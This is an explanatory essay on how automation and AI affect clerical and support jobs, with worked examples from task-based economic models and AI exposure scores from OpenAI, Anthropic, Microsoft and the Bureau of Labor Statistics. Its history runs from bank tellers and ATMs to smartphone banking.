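Customers still had to go to a branch for many things a cash machine could not do. Smartphone banking ended most of those visits, and David Oks argues in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026) that this finally displaced tellers. The cash machine did some of the teller's tasks within the branch, he writes, while the phone made the branch itself unnecessary. The number of branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 percent. Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

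The two main counts of tellers differ widely. Oks counts only full-time tellers. The official totals in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* and, for 2016, from an older version of the same page that CareerPlanner reposted.

| Year | All teller jobs | Full-time tellers only |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 500,000 | – |
| 2002 | 527,000 | – |
| 2010 | – | 332,000 |
| 2016 | 502,700 | 235,000 |
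| 2022 | – | 164,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | – |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 | – |

The official total for 2016 is more than twice the full-time count. Part-time work can't explain the whole gap, because the bureau says most tellers work full time. The figures probably come from different surveys that classify some bank staff differently. Both show a large decline, but it starts earlier in the full-time count, which fell by 29 percent between 2010 and 2016. The official total was still near its 1985 level in 2016, then fell by a third over the next nine years.

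The later date does not contradict Oks, since customers took years to get used to banking on their phones. But his evidence is mainly about timing. He has no comparison like Lawrence and Lowell, because no one introduced phone banking in one city and not its neighbor, and his essay does not separate the phone's effect from that of bank mergers or the pandemic. Online banking on computers also came earlier, in the 1990s. The best evidence that phones mattered is that most of the branch closures were in wealthier areas, where customers took up digital banking first.

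Vance told his interviewer that there are more tellers now than when the cash machine was invented, and Oks replies that there are far fewer. The answer depends on the starting point. The University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* puts the number at just under 300,000 in 1970, which would make Vance narrowly right, although the number has been falling for years. The bureau expects it to keep falling because there are fewer branches and because machines can now issue bank cards or connect a customer to a teller by video. The bureau still expects about 26,800 openings a year as tellers retire or change jobs, so much of the decline could again happen through reduced hiring.

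Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes AI and jobs as still being in an "ATM phase." Oks partly agrees. He expects little displacement while firms fit AI into jobs designed for people, but much more once they reorganize around it. More generally, he claims that workers lose their jobs when a new way of doing things makes their tasks irrelevant, and seldom because a machine takes over those tasks.

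Machines took over connecting local calls and displaced most young telephone operators, because that task was nearly their whole job. People went on making the same calls through the same exchanges. Bank tellers, by contrast, had other tasks, and banks had reasons to open more branches. By that standard, a data entry keyer is more like the operator and an executive assistant is more like the teller.

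### Work that moves to the customer

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, extends the teller example to AI. He argued in two 2026 articles that AI will displace many workers by letting their customers do the work. In his Financial Times column *AI automation anxiety*, he predicts a "self-service economy." According to AI Directory's *FT AI self service economy shifts work to customers*, he thinks people should ask whether customers still need someone to do a job, instead of the usual question of whether a machine can do it.

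His main example is the laundress. Many families in nineteenth-century cities paid someone else to wash their clothes, even if they did their own cooking and sewing. The laundress lost this work because her customers bought washing machines and did the washing at home, not because a machine replaced her in a laundry. Families also washed more often, so housewives had more unpaid laundry to do.

According to Frey (2026), in *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork*, AI is extending self-service to work that requires years of training. About one in four Americans used AI to help with their taxes, and more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about their health by January 2026. Frey asked it how to get rid of a rat in his garden, but the trap it suggested didn't work. He thinks people notice the fee they save but overlook the evening it takes to do the work themselves. They may also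 get worse results, because an accountant can point out a deduction that her client didn't know to ask about.

Official statistics count only paid hours, so they leave out the customer's time. At an invented bank, customers make 1,000 deposits a month. Each deposit takes a teller six minutes and the customer 15, including the trip and the wait. If 800 deposits move to a phone app and take the customer three minutes each, the tellers' hours fall from 100 to 20, and the bank's output per paid hour rises fivefold. Customers' hours fall from 250 to 90. When their time is included, output per hour only about triples.

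So Frey is right that the official figure would exaggerate the gain, but these customers are also better off. They were already spending time on the task, and self-service reduced that time, as with dialing a call or using a cash machine. Frey's complaint about busywork is much stronger for washing clothes, filing taxes and most of what secretaries did for managers, because people used to hand that work to someone else and now have to do it themselves.

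Many customers who now serve themselves could never have paid for the service. Frey himself gives the example of a family that used an AI chatbot to find duplicate charges in a hospital bill and cut it from $195,000 to under $33,000. When people would otherwise have gone without an accountant or a lawyer, self-service displaces nobody. The economist Diane Coyle agrees with Frey that digital tools have mainly moved work from paid to unpaid and that statisticians collect very little data on it. But Coyle (2026), in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age*, points out that Americans spend six working days a year dealing with government bureaucracy, and that AI could reduce this unpaid work.

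Whether customers share in the savings depends on the business. Oks notes that shoppers were happy to fetch their own goods in discount stores, partly because prices were lower, while telephone companies charged more after giving their customers a dial. Customers' choice is also limited. Telephone subscribers had to dial once their city converted to dial service. Nobody had to use a cash machine in 1977, and when Citibank put them in its branches, customers at one in Queens mostly preferred to wait for a teller. But bank customers who still want a teller may now have to travel farther, because other people's use of banking apps has helped close their branch.

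## How do economists explain which jobs machines take?

Economists break jobs into tasks and ask whether a worker or a machine can do each task more cheaply. They use this approach to explain, for example, why one machine took over nearly all the work of telephone operators, while bank tellers lost their most common tasks but kept their jobs for decades. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) traces the approach to a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, and most economic work on AI and jobs now builds on it. The best-known version dates from 2003 and was meant to explain why computers replaced some workers and made others more valuable.

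### Tasks that follow rules

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane argued that computers follow stored instructions quickly and exactly, so they could take over a task only if a programmer could write down what to do in every case that might come up. The economists called such tasks routine.

A task is "routine" in this sense if people can write out the rules for doing it, even if it is rare or interesting. Millions of people drive through city traffic every day, but in 2003 nobody could write out the rules for doing it, so it counted as non-routine. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described this kind of knowledge in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." Autor and his co-authors also separated manual tasks from tasks that deal with information or people, which gave them four groups.

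| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Information and people** | Record keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. Computers replace many workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others. Computers strongly complement workers. |
| **Manual** | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace many workers. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Computers have little effect either way. |

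Most of a typist's or file clerk's work belongs in the top left cell. Earlier office machines increased the number of clerks because they gave businesses more information to handle, and only people could handle it. Computers also increased the amount of information, but they could handle it themselves.

### What cheaper computing does to pay

The model turns the top row and the bottom left cell of the table into an equation for output:

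Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labor, C is computing and L_N is non-routine labor. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much non-routine work matters. The model adds routine labor and computing together because it treats them as perfect substitutes, meaning a unit of one can replace a unit of the other. Non-routine labor multiplies the result, so more routine work, whether done by people or computers, makes each non-routine worker more productive.

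An employer who can get a unit of routine work from a computer for 50 cents will not pay a clerk more than 50 cents for it. Once computers are cheap enough for firms to use, the wage for routine work equals the price of computing and falls with it. The wage for non-routine work rises because each non-routine worker has more routine work to build on.

Suppose β is 0.5, so routine and non-routine work matter equally. Let θ be the amount of routine work, done by clerks and computers together, per unit of non-routine labor. A worker's wage is the extra output from one more unit of her work, so the routine wage is 0.5/√θ and the non-routine wage is 0.5 × √θ. If computing costs 0.5, firms buy it until θ reaches 1. If the price falls to 0.25, they buy it until θ reaches 4.

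| Price of computing | Routine work per unit of non-routine labor | Routine wage | Non-routine wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The effect on a worker depends on what else she can do. Someone equally good at routine and non-routine work doubles her pay by moving to non-routine tasks. A bookkeeper who does two units of routine work in the time she would need for one non-routine unit earned 1.0 before. She now earns 0.5 if she stays and 1.0 if she switches. A clerk who is five times as good at routine work stays in it, and his pay halves from 2.5 to 1.25. Firms use much more routine work than before, but computers supply all of the increase and fewer people do it.

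In this model, everyone who wants to switch can do so at once. Displaced telephone operators, especially those over 25, found switching much harder. The model explains which work loses value better than it explains what happens to the people who did that work.

The equation also leaves out the workers in the bottom right cell of the table, because Autor and his co-authors thought computers neither replaced nor helped them much. The model therefore makes no prediction about cleaners, cooks or carers.

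### Did routine work decline?

To test the model, Autor and colleagues needed to know what people did at work over four decades. The US Labor Department had sent examiners into workplaces to rate more than 12,000 occupations on requirements such as mathematical reasoning, finger dexterity and working to set standards. The economists matched these ratings with census and household survey data. They then converted the ratings for each type of task to percentiles of the jobs in 1960, so the 1960 average is 50.

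| Type of task | 1960 | 1970 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine, analytic | 50.0 | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Non-routine, dealing with people | 50.0 | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| Routine, information | 50.0 | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| Routine, manual | 50.0 | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| Non-routine, manual | 50.0 | 46.2 | 41.3 |

Both kinds of routine work increased in the 1960s and then declined, which is roughly the timing one would expect if computers caused the decline. Between 1970 and 1998, routine information work fell by 16.6 points among women but only 4.2 among men, as one would expect if much of the change happened in clerical jobs.

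Industries that had more routine work in 1960 later adopted more computers. Where the routine share had been 10 points higher, about 13 percentage points more workers used a computer in 1997. The relationship is clear but loose, because the 1960 share accounts for only a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries. From the 1970s on, industries that computerized faster also moved away from routine tasks faster. Those industries had shown no significant difference in the 1960s, which makes it less likely that the shift was already under way.

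Jobs also changed while keeping their names. According to the Labor Department's 1976 career handbook, most secretaries typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. According to the 2000 edition, many trained new staff and did research on the internet. The occupations where computer use grew fastest between 1984 and 1997 tended to have the largest drops in routine information work between the examiners' 1977 and 1991 ratings. There was no such link for routine manual work.

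The ratings are a crude measure. Examiners covered service jobs thinly, and "working to set standards" is a rough stand-in for clerical routine. When the economists tried a broader mix of ratings, the link between computers and routine information work was statistically significant only in the 1990s. The steady decline in non-routine manual work does not support the expectation that physical jobs will last, but the rating behind it measures coordination of eye, hand and foot, which describes truck driving better than care work.

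### Tasks on a line

Economists can drop the distinction between routine and non-routine work and still use tasks to explain automation. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the version that many of them now use, and *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) sets it out in a simple form. Every task in the economy is a point z on a line from 0 to 1. Tasks near 0 suit machines, and tasks near 1 suit people. A worker produces a_L(z) units of task z per hour, and a machine produces a_K(z). If w is the hourly wage and r is the hourly cost of the machine, firms give the task to the machine when

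r / a_K(z) < w / a_L(z)

or in other words when the machine costs less per unit. Somewhere on the line is a point z* where the two costs are equal. Machines do everything to the left of it.

Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and a machine costs $12. The clerk sorts 20 claim forms an hour, at $1.50 each, while the machine sorts 60, at 20 cents each, so the employer uses the machine for the forms. The clerk settles four complaints an hour, at $7.50 each, while the machine settles only one, at $12, so the clerk keeps that work. If the machine's hourly cost falls to $6, the employer uses it for complaints too, even though it is no better at settling them than before.

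With AI, someone usually has to check the result. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, add this to the cost. A task that takes a person one hour costs w, and the AI version costs the computing plus v hours of human review and correction. Firms automate when

cost of computing < (1 − v) × w

When labor costs $30 an hour, an hour-long task that needs 12 minutes of review (v = 0.2) is worth automating if the computing costs less than $24. If review takes 57 minutes, the computing has to cost less than $1.50. If review takes as long as doing the work, automating saves no money, however cheap the computing is.

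Economists describe two opposing effects on workers' pay when a machine takes over a task. Through the displacement effect, workers do a smaller share of the economy's tasks and so receive a smaller share of its income. Through the productivity effect, production becomes cheaper and output rises, which increases demand for workers in the tasks they still do.

In the simplest version of the model, where buyers spend the same amount on every task, labor's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 80 percent of tasks and output per worker is 100, so the average wage is 80. Machines then take over another tenth of the tasks, leaving people with 70 percent. If output per worker rises to 110, the wage falls to 77, and if it rises to 120, the wage rises to 84. Output per worker has to grow by about 14 percent to keep the wage at 80. Software that is only slightly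 cheaper than a clerk displaces nearly as much labor as software that is far cheaper, but it produces much less growth to make up for the loss.

### New work

The third effect is that firms invent tasks that people do better than machines, which raises workers' share of income again. In the model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), new tasks always increase demand for labor. In the example, if new tasks bring workers' share back from 70 to 75 percent while output per worker is 110, the wage is 82.50, higher than before automation. From industry data, they concluded that employment had grown more slowly in the previous three decades because of faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, fewer new tasks and slow productivity growth.

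Estimates of how much work is new depend on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* estimates that 18 percent of workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. It adds that new work pays more because it needs expertise that few people have. A displaced data entry clerk may not have that expertise, so new work is less promising for them.

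New work may also come too late for the people who need it. Esposito and Zhang contrast a software company that uses AI to resolve support tickets with an entrepreneur who uses it to build a new product. The software company already has customers and a queue of tickets, so it can cut human hours as soon as the AI works. The entrepreneur has to find customers before hiring anyone. In their simulation, a sudden jump in AI efficiency cuts hired hours by 4.6 percent at once. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most about a quarter of a percent and recover after roughly seven years. These figures cover the whole economy, so support workers could lose a far larger share of their hours while other people gain work.

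### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

In the models so far, each task goes separately to the cheapest worker or machine. But employers hire people for jobs, and a person in a job usually has to do all of it. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, use this to explain why computers had opposite effects on two clerical occupations. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against records and worked out prices. Computers could do much of both jobs, yet Autor and Thompson's estimates show very different changes in employment and typical hourly pay (adjusted for inflation).

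| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The difference, they argue, is which tasks computers left to workers. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problems that take training to solve. The job became more demanding, fewer people qualified for it, and pay rose. Inventory clerks lost the expert part of their work, such as pricing, and kept counting, weighing and stocking shelves. More people could now do the job, so employment grew and pay fell.

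Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a field. Occupations that lost expert tasks, or gained simple ones, tended to have falling relative wages and growing employment. Occupations that lost simple tasks showed the opposite pattern. Separately, employment grew in occupations whose total number of tasks increased and shrank in those where it decreased. These findings help explain why employment in routine jobs fell in many countries while wages in those jobs often did not.

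The explanation is more convincing for inventory clerks than for accounting clerks. Removing the hardest task from a job lets in people who could not do it. Removing an easy task does not disqualify anyone who could already do the hard ones, so it is less clear why the supply of accounting clerks should shrink. A simpler explanation is that a business needs its books kept only once, and software lets fewer people keep them. If the least skilled clerks left first, average pay would also rise. Autor and Thompson accept that demand may have become saturated in this way, although they assume in their model that it did not.

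By the same logic, AI would affect clerks differently depending on what they are good at. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers with different strengths. They expect AI to lower the earnings of office workers who specialize in processing information and raise those of colleagues who are better at dealing with customers and coordinating others.

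### Tasks that are hard to separate

Employers sometimes keep a task in a human job even when a machine can do it, because separating it from the rest of the job costs too much. Autor and Thompson give the example of filing travel receipts. It takes no expertise, but only the traveler knows why she took the taxi.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks that can be split between AI and a worker at some cost. If the cost is low, the bundle is weak, so AI does one task by itself and a person does the other for a smaller share of the revenue. If the cost is high, the bundle is strong, so AI helps with one task while the worker still sells the whole service. Workers in weak bundles lose out if customers don't buy much more when the price falls.

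In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives three reasons why the tasks in a job are hard to separate. First, firms may not know beforehand which tasks a customer will need. A call about a simple software bug can turn into a serious account problem, and passing the caller back and forth between AI and a person is expensive. Second, doing one task sometimes improves another. For example, a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better. Third, when AI drafts something and a person signs it, banks and regulators want to know whom to hold responsible if it is wrong.

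Garicano argues that travel agents had a weak bundle because customers could easily book flights online without them. Employment at travel agencies is more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000. The agents who stayed turned to planning expensive trips, and average weekly pay at agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Garicano also contrasts bookkeeping clerks, whose numbers the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects to fall 6 percent by 2034, with accountants and auditors, whose numbers it projects to grow 5 percent. A well-known 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the chance of automating accountants at 94 percent. Both examples fit the theory, but he chose them knowing how they had turned out, and it is harder to say in advance which bundles are strong.

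Even a task that AI does well may not be worth handing over if it sits between tasks that AI can't do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence of steps, so the savings depend on whether the steps that AI can do are next to each other. Suppose a clerk changes a customer's address by reading an email, finding the account, updating the record and writing a confirmation, and each step takes three minutes. Each time the clerk hands work to the software, it takes two minutes to do so and check the result. If the software does only the second and fourth steps, there are two hand-offs, and the job takes 10 minutes instead of 12. If it does the second and third, there is one hand-off, and the job takes eight. If it does all four, the clerk spends two minutes.

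### Spending more time on what is left

In Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, losing a task can make a worker more valuable. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and from a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer in which one bad step ruins the whole product. Output is the quality of every task multiplied together:

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

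A worker divides her hours among the n tasks, and the quality of each rises with the time she gives it. When a machine takes over a task, she has more time for the others.

Suppose a worker spends two hours on each of four tasks. Each task then has a quality of 1, quality rises in proportion to time, and her output is the product of the four qualities, which is 1. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, she can spend two hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three. Their quality rises to 1.33, and output to 1.33³, or about 2.4. Even if the machine did its task at only 42 percent of her original quality, total output would be no lower than before. With three tasks automated, she spends all eight hours on the last one and output reaches 4. Automating that task too at quality 1 would cut output back to 1, so the firm has good reason to keep her until machines do much better.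 Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adding up the tasks AI can do, as exposure scores do, overstates displacement when tasks depend on each other like this.

The example exaggerates the benefit for much clerical work because it assumes that doubling the time spent on a task doubles the quality. That may be true of preparing a legal case, but not of booking a meeting room.

The number of tasks in a job also affects whether firms automate it. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that firms gain much more from automating a job's last task than one task among many. Suppose 100 people in the same job cost a company $6 million a year, and automating a task costs $10 million. If the job consists of only that task, the investment pays for itself in 20 months. If it is one of 20 equal tasks, the company saves at most $300,000 a year and needs at least 33 years to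 recover the money. A job can therefore look safe for a long time and then disappear quickly once other firms' software has taken over all but one or two of its tasks. Imas's main examples are truck drivers and warehouse workers, which weakens the case that physical jobs as a group will outlast office jobs.

### When a lower price creates jobs

Automation that makes each worker more productive can lead to more jobs or fewer, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this as the elasticity of demand, the percentage increase in sales for each 1 percent cut in price. Suppose 100 workers become twice as productive and the price of what they make falls by half. (The elasticity here stays the same at every price.)

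| Elasticity of demand | Sales, if 100 before | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 |

Employment grows above 1 and shrinks below 1. American banks were close to the middle row after cash machines arrived, because new branches replaced most of the teller jobs that existing branches lost.

Most clerks are in a worse position than this, because customers don't buy clerical work directly. Suppose claims clerks' labor makes up 10 percent of the price of an insurance policy, and software doubles the number of claims each clerk can handle. The policy becomes only 5 percent cheaper. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, which created 41 new jobs in the table, sales rise by just 8 percent, and the insurer needs 54 clerks for every 100 it had. Workers whose labor makes up most of the price, such as self-employed translators, have a better chance of gaining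 customers when they get faster.

When clerical work gets cheaper, firms may also use more of it per sale. An insurer could phone every customer after a claim, a service nobody paid for before. Something similar probably happened with secretaries, whose numbers grew through the 1970s while typing machines improved.

### What the models imply for support work

Many support tasks have the features that make a task easy to automate in these models. A clerk's task is usually already handed from one person to another. An insurer that sends forms to a processing room, or a manager who hands over a letter, has found a way to describe the work and get the result back, so software can often take the clerk's place. Tasks within the manager's own job may have no such hand-off, and someone would have to create one. Clerical tasks also tend to come with forms and written procedures, which make them easy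 to specify, and a reader can check an address or a two-paragraph letter in moments.

The same costs explain self-service. In the earlier example of a short letter, typing it cost a professional $6.52 of her own time, slightly less than having an assistant do it. If she now spends two minutes telling a chatbot what she wants and two minutes checking the draft, the letter costs her $2.17. Her job survives because its parts are hard to separate, and the chatbot lets her keep the letter as one of those parts. Using a formal model, Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a strong bundle of tasks can protect the expert's job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. Assistants may therefore be at greater risk when their boss's tasks are hard to separate.

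Clerical jobs differ a great deal. Data entry keyers have one main task, which is easy to check, so they should be among the first displaced under both Garicano's and Imas's arguments. A general secretary in the typewriter era did much besides typing, including handling a mix of requests that nobody could predict that morning, and an executive assistant's day is probably still like that. Customer service agents are somewhere in between, since most calls may be simple but nobody knows in advance which ones. Under these models, typists and data entry clerks would be displaced well before executive assistants.

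In a July 2026 talk, as summarized in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano predicted that AI will quickly take over jobs made of clean tasks with results that are easy to verify, but that these will be a few percent of all jobs. Office and administrative support alone is 11.4 percent of American employment, so if he is right, most clerks will not be among the first to be displaced.

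The models contain nothing specific to clerks. A programmer who writes a small function to a clear specification is also doing a separable task, and a test can check the result in a second. The models are a good reason to expect narrow, checkable desk work to be automated early, but only a weak reason to expect clerks to be displaced before other desk workers.

### Where language models break the routine rule

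In 2003, Autor and his co-authors gave legal writing and medical diagnosis as examples of work that computers would help people do. Language models like ChatGPT now draft contracts and suggest diagnoses. Nobody has written down the rules for either task, so the models learned from examples. A lawyer may be unable to explain what makes a clause well written, but she and thousands of others have written good clauses that a model can learn from. People still know more than they can tell, as Polanyi observed, but that no longer prevents a machine from doing a task when people have recorded enough of the results. Physical skills leave much less of a written record for models to learn from.

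The 2003 paper limited its claim to the computers of the time. It noted that programs that recognize patterns were in development but had played little part so far, and that language software still failed on idioms and complicated sentences.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's line of tasks still applies because it never depended on rules. Language models raised the productivity of machines at many points on it. In the 2003 equation, some of the work counted in L_N now belongs in the brackets with computing, so workers who moved to escape cheaper computers may be exposed again. In the earlier example, the bookkeeper kept her pay at 1.0 by leaving routine work. If she moved into drafting letters and reports, and AI can now draft for 0.25 a unit, her wage falls to 0.25. Secretaries made a similar move when they took on research, training and some of the work of paralegals and accountants. AI can now do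 parts of that work, as well as parts of the paralegals' and accountants' own jobs. This makes the order in which desk workers are displaced harder to predict than it was in 2003.

Software that follows rules needs less checking than a language model. Once a programmer has tested a payroll program, it treats the same case the same way every month, so nobody has to check each payslip. A language model can handle a form no programmer planned for, but it can also get an ordinary one wrong, so someone may have to check each result. Suppose a clerk paid $30 an hour takes six minutes to process a form, at a cost of $3. A language model might do it for five cents but need 90 seconds of checking at the same wage, for a total of 80 cents. Free computing would save the company only another five cents a form, while a model reliable enough to need no checking would save 75.

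## Which jobs can today's AI do?

Language models learn from examples, so economists can no longer identify the tasks a machine could do by checking which ones follow written rules. Researchers instead rate tasks one by one and combine the ratings into an exposure score for each occupation. In nearly all of these scores, office work is far more exposed than cleaning or care work. The scores differ on whether clerks are more exposed than programmers, analysts and writers.

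### From a task list to a score

Most of the scores start from O\*NET, a US government database that lists some 19,000 tasks for about 1,000 occupations. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced rating rules that many later researchers have reused. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Under these rules, a rater asks whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. If the model could do so by itself, the task scores 1. If someone would first have to build extra software around it, such as a link to the office calendar, the task scores 0.5. Any other task scores 0.

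The table applies these rules to a secretary with five tasks. The ratings and hours are invented, but the arithmetic follows the real method, which gives double weight to tasks central to the job.

| Task | Weight | What could halve the time | Score | Share of her week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters | 2 | Language model alone | 1 | 20% |
| Schedule appointments | 2 | Model plus extra software | 0.5 | 15% |
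| Answer callers | 2 | Model plus extra software | 0.5 | 30% |
| File paper documents | 1 | Neither | 0 | 20% |
| Set up meeting rooms | 1 | Neither | 0 | 15% |

The weighted scores come to 4 out of a possible 8, so her exposure is 0.5. It would be 0.25 if only the letters counted, and 0.75 if the tasks that need extra software counted in full. Eloundou and colleagues published all three versions, and their human raters' averages across all occupations were 0.14 with those tasks left out, 0.30 with them counted at half and 0.46 with them counted in full. Much of the measured exposure therefore depends on software that did not exist when the raters scored the tasks.

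Letters, appointments and callers fill 65 percent of the secretary's week. If each took half as long, she would save about a third of her time but still do all five tasks, so an exposure of 0.5 does not mean that a machine could do half of her job.

Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rate the tasks, and their ratings agreed about two-thirds of the time. The human raters gave their highest scores to survey researchers, writers and interpreters. GPT-4 ranked mathematicians first and also put correspondence clerks and proofreaders in its top five.

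The human raters usually didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, casino cashiers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions," but only the merchants can do all of it on a computer. Counting every task equally also gave odd results. Barbers came out as fairly exposed, presumably because booking and bookkeeping counted as much as cutting hair.

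### Scores from real conversations

The ratings estimate which tasks AI could do. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured how much of this work people were already doing with Claude. They counted a task only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it as possible for AI and it appeared often enough in work-related use. Tasks that Claude mostly did by itself got full weight, and tasks that people did together with Claude got half. The researchers then averaged the tasks, weighting each by the time it takes.

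Suppose people often use Claude to help write letters, companies have automated scheduling with it, and hardly anyone uses it to answer callers. The secretary's observed exposure is then 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1, or 25 percent. Answering callers adds nothing, although the raters thought AI could help with it.

Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 74.5 percent, according to CMSWire, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1, data entry keyers at 67.1, medical record specialists at 66.7 and market research analysts at 64.8. About 30 percent of workers were in occupations that had zero observed exposure, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers.

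Observed use was far below what raters judged possible. They judged that language models could help with 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs and 90 percent in office and administrative jobs, but Claude covered only 33 percent of the computer and mathematical tasks. Some of the gap comes from legal limits, the need for special software or the need for someone to check the result. For example, the raters thought a model could speed up authorizing prescription refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude doing it.

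Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their exposure scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment growth projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of additional exposure. That is a gap of about 4.5 points between an occupation with 75 percent exposure and one with none, which is small for a decade. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings alone did not predict the projections.

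Since late 2022, unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers had not clearly risen compared with the group with zero exposure, though the method could miss a difference of less than about one percentage point. People aged 22 to 25 may have been affected. They started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant, and older workers had no such drop. Young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to school.

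Microsoft's researchers used a different company's conversations and got a different order. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They sorted the conversations into 332 general work activities, such as responding to customer inquiries, which many occupations share. An activity adds to an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of use. The amount it adds is

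completion rate × scope × importance in the job

where scope is the share of conversations in which Copilot could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If Copilot completes the task 80 percent of the time, the scope is 50 percent and the activity is a tenth of the job, it adds 0.04. A score of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a third of a job, and the scores are useful mainly for comparing occupations.

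| Clerical and support work | Score | Other desk work | Score | In-person services | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and record clerks | 0.33 | Media and communication workers | 0.38 | Food and beverage servers | 0.20 |
| Financial clerks | 0.24 | Computer occupations | 0.29 | Cooks and food preparation workers | 0.15 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.24 | Business operations specialists | 0.24 | Building cleaners and pest control workers | 0.08 |
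| Other office support workers | 0.25 | Lawyers and judges | 0.17 | Home health aides and nursing assistants | 0.04 |

Information and record clerks, a group that includes customer service representatives and receptionists, score slightly higher than computer workers in the Copilot data, while programmers are ahead in Anthropic's data. Much of this difference probably reflects each company's customers, since programmers use Claude heavily and Copilot was a general chatbot.

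Some of Microsoft's other scores are hard to believe. Hotel porters and concierges score 0.30, more than secretaries, and food servers score more than lawyers. Much of a concierge's work is explaining things to people, which chatbots also do a lot. Tomlinson and colleagues corrected for physical tasks in the half of the score that measures what Copilot did, but not in the half that measures what users wanted. The scores for in-person jobs that involve a lot of talking are therefore probably too high.

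### Official rankings

The US government now groups occupations by exposure too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, combines five sources covering 831 occupations. Three estimate what AI could do: Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, a study in which an older OpenAI model applied the same rules, and a survey that asked people whether ten uses of AI were related to the abilities jobs require. The other two are Anthropic's and Microsoft's scores.

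Within each source, the statisticians gave every occupation a rank equal to the share of occupations that scored lower. For each occupation, they then took the median of its three ranks for what AI could do and the median of its two ranks for AI use. Suppose billing clerks rank at 0.80, 0.88 and 0.92 for what AI could do and at 0.70 and 0.90 for AI use. Their medians are 0.88 and 0.80. An algorithm grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians into four categories, from low to very high exposure.

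The bureau warns that a category does not forecast employment, wages or adoption, or separate tasks AI would take over from tasks it would help with. The estimates of what AI could do assume technology from mid-2023 or earlier, and most of the sources leave out images and video. All five treat a job as a list of independent tasks or abilities, which can overstate displacement, as Gans and Goldfarb argued.

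The categories have two other weaknesses. Ranks can't show progress, because if AI became twice as useful in every occupation, the ranking would stay the same. The five sources also aren't fully independent. Anthropic counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues' ratings allow it, so three of the five depend on one set of rules from 2023.

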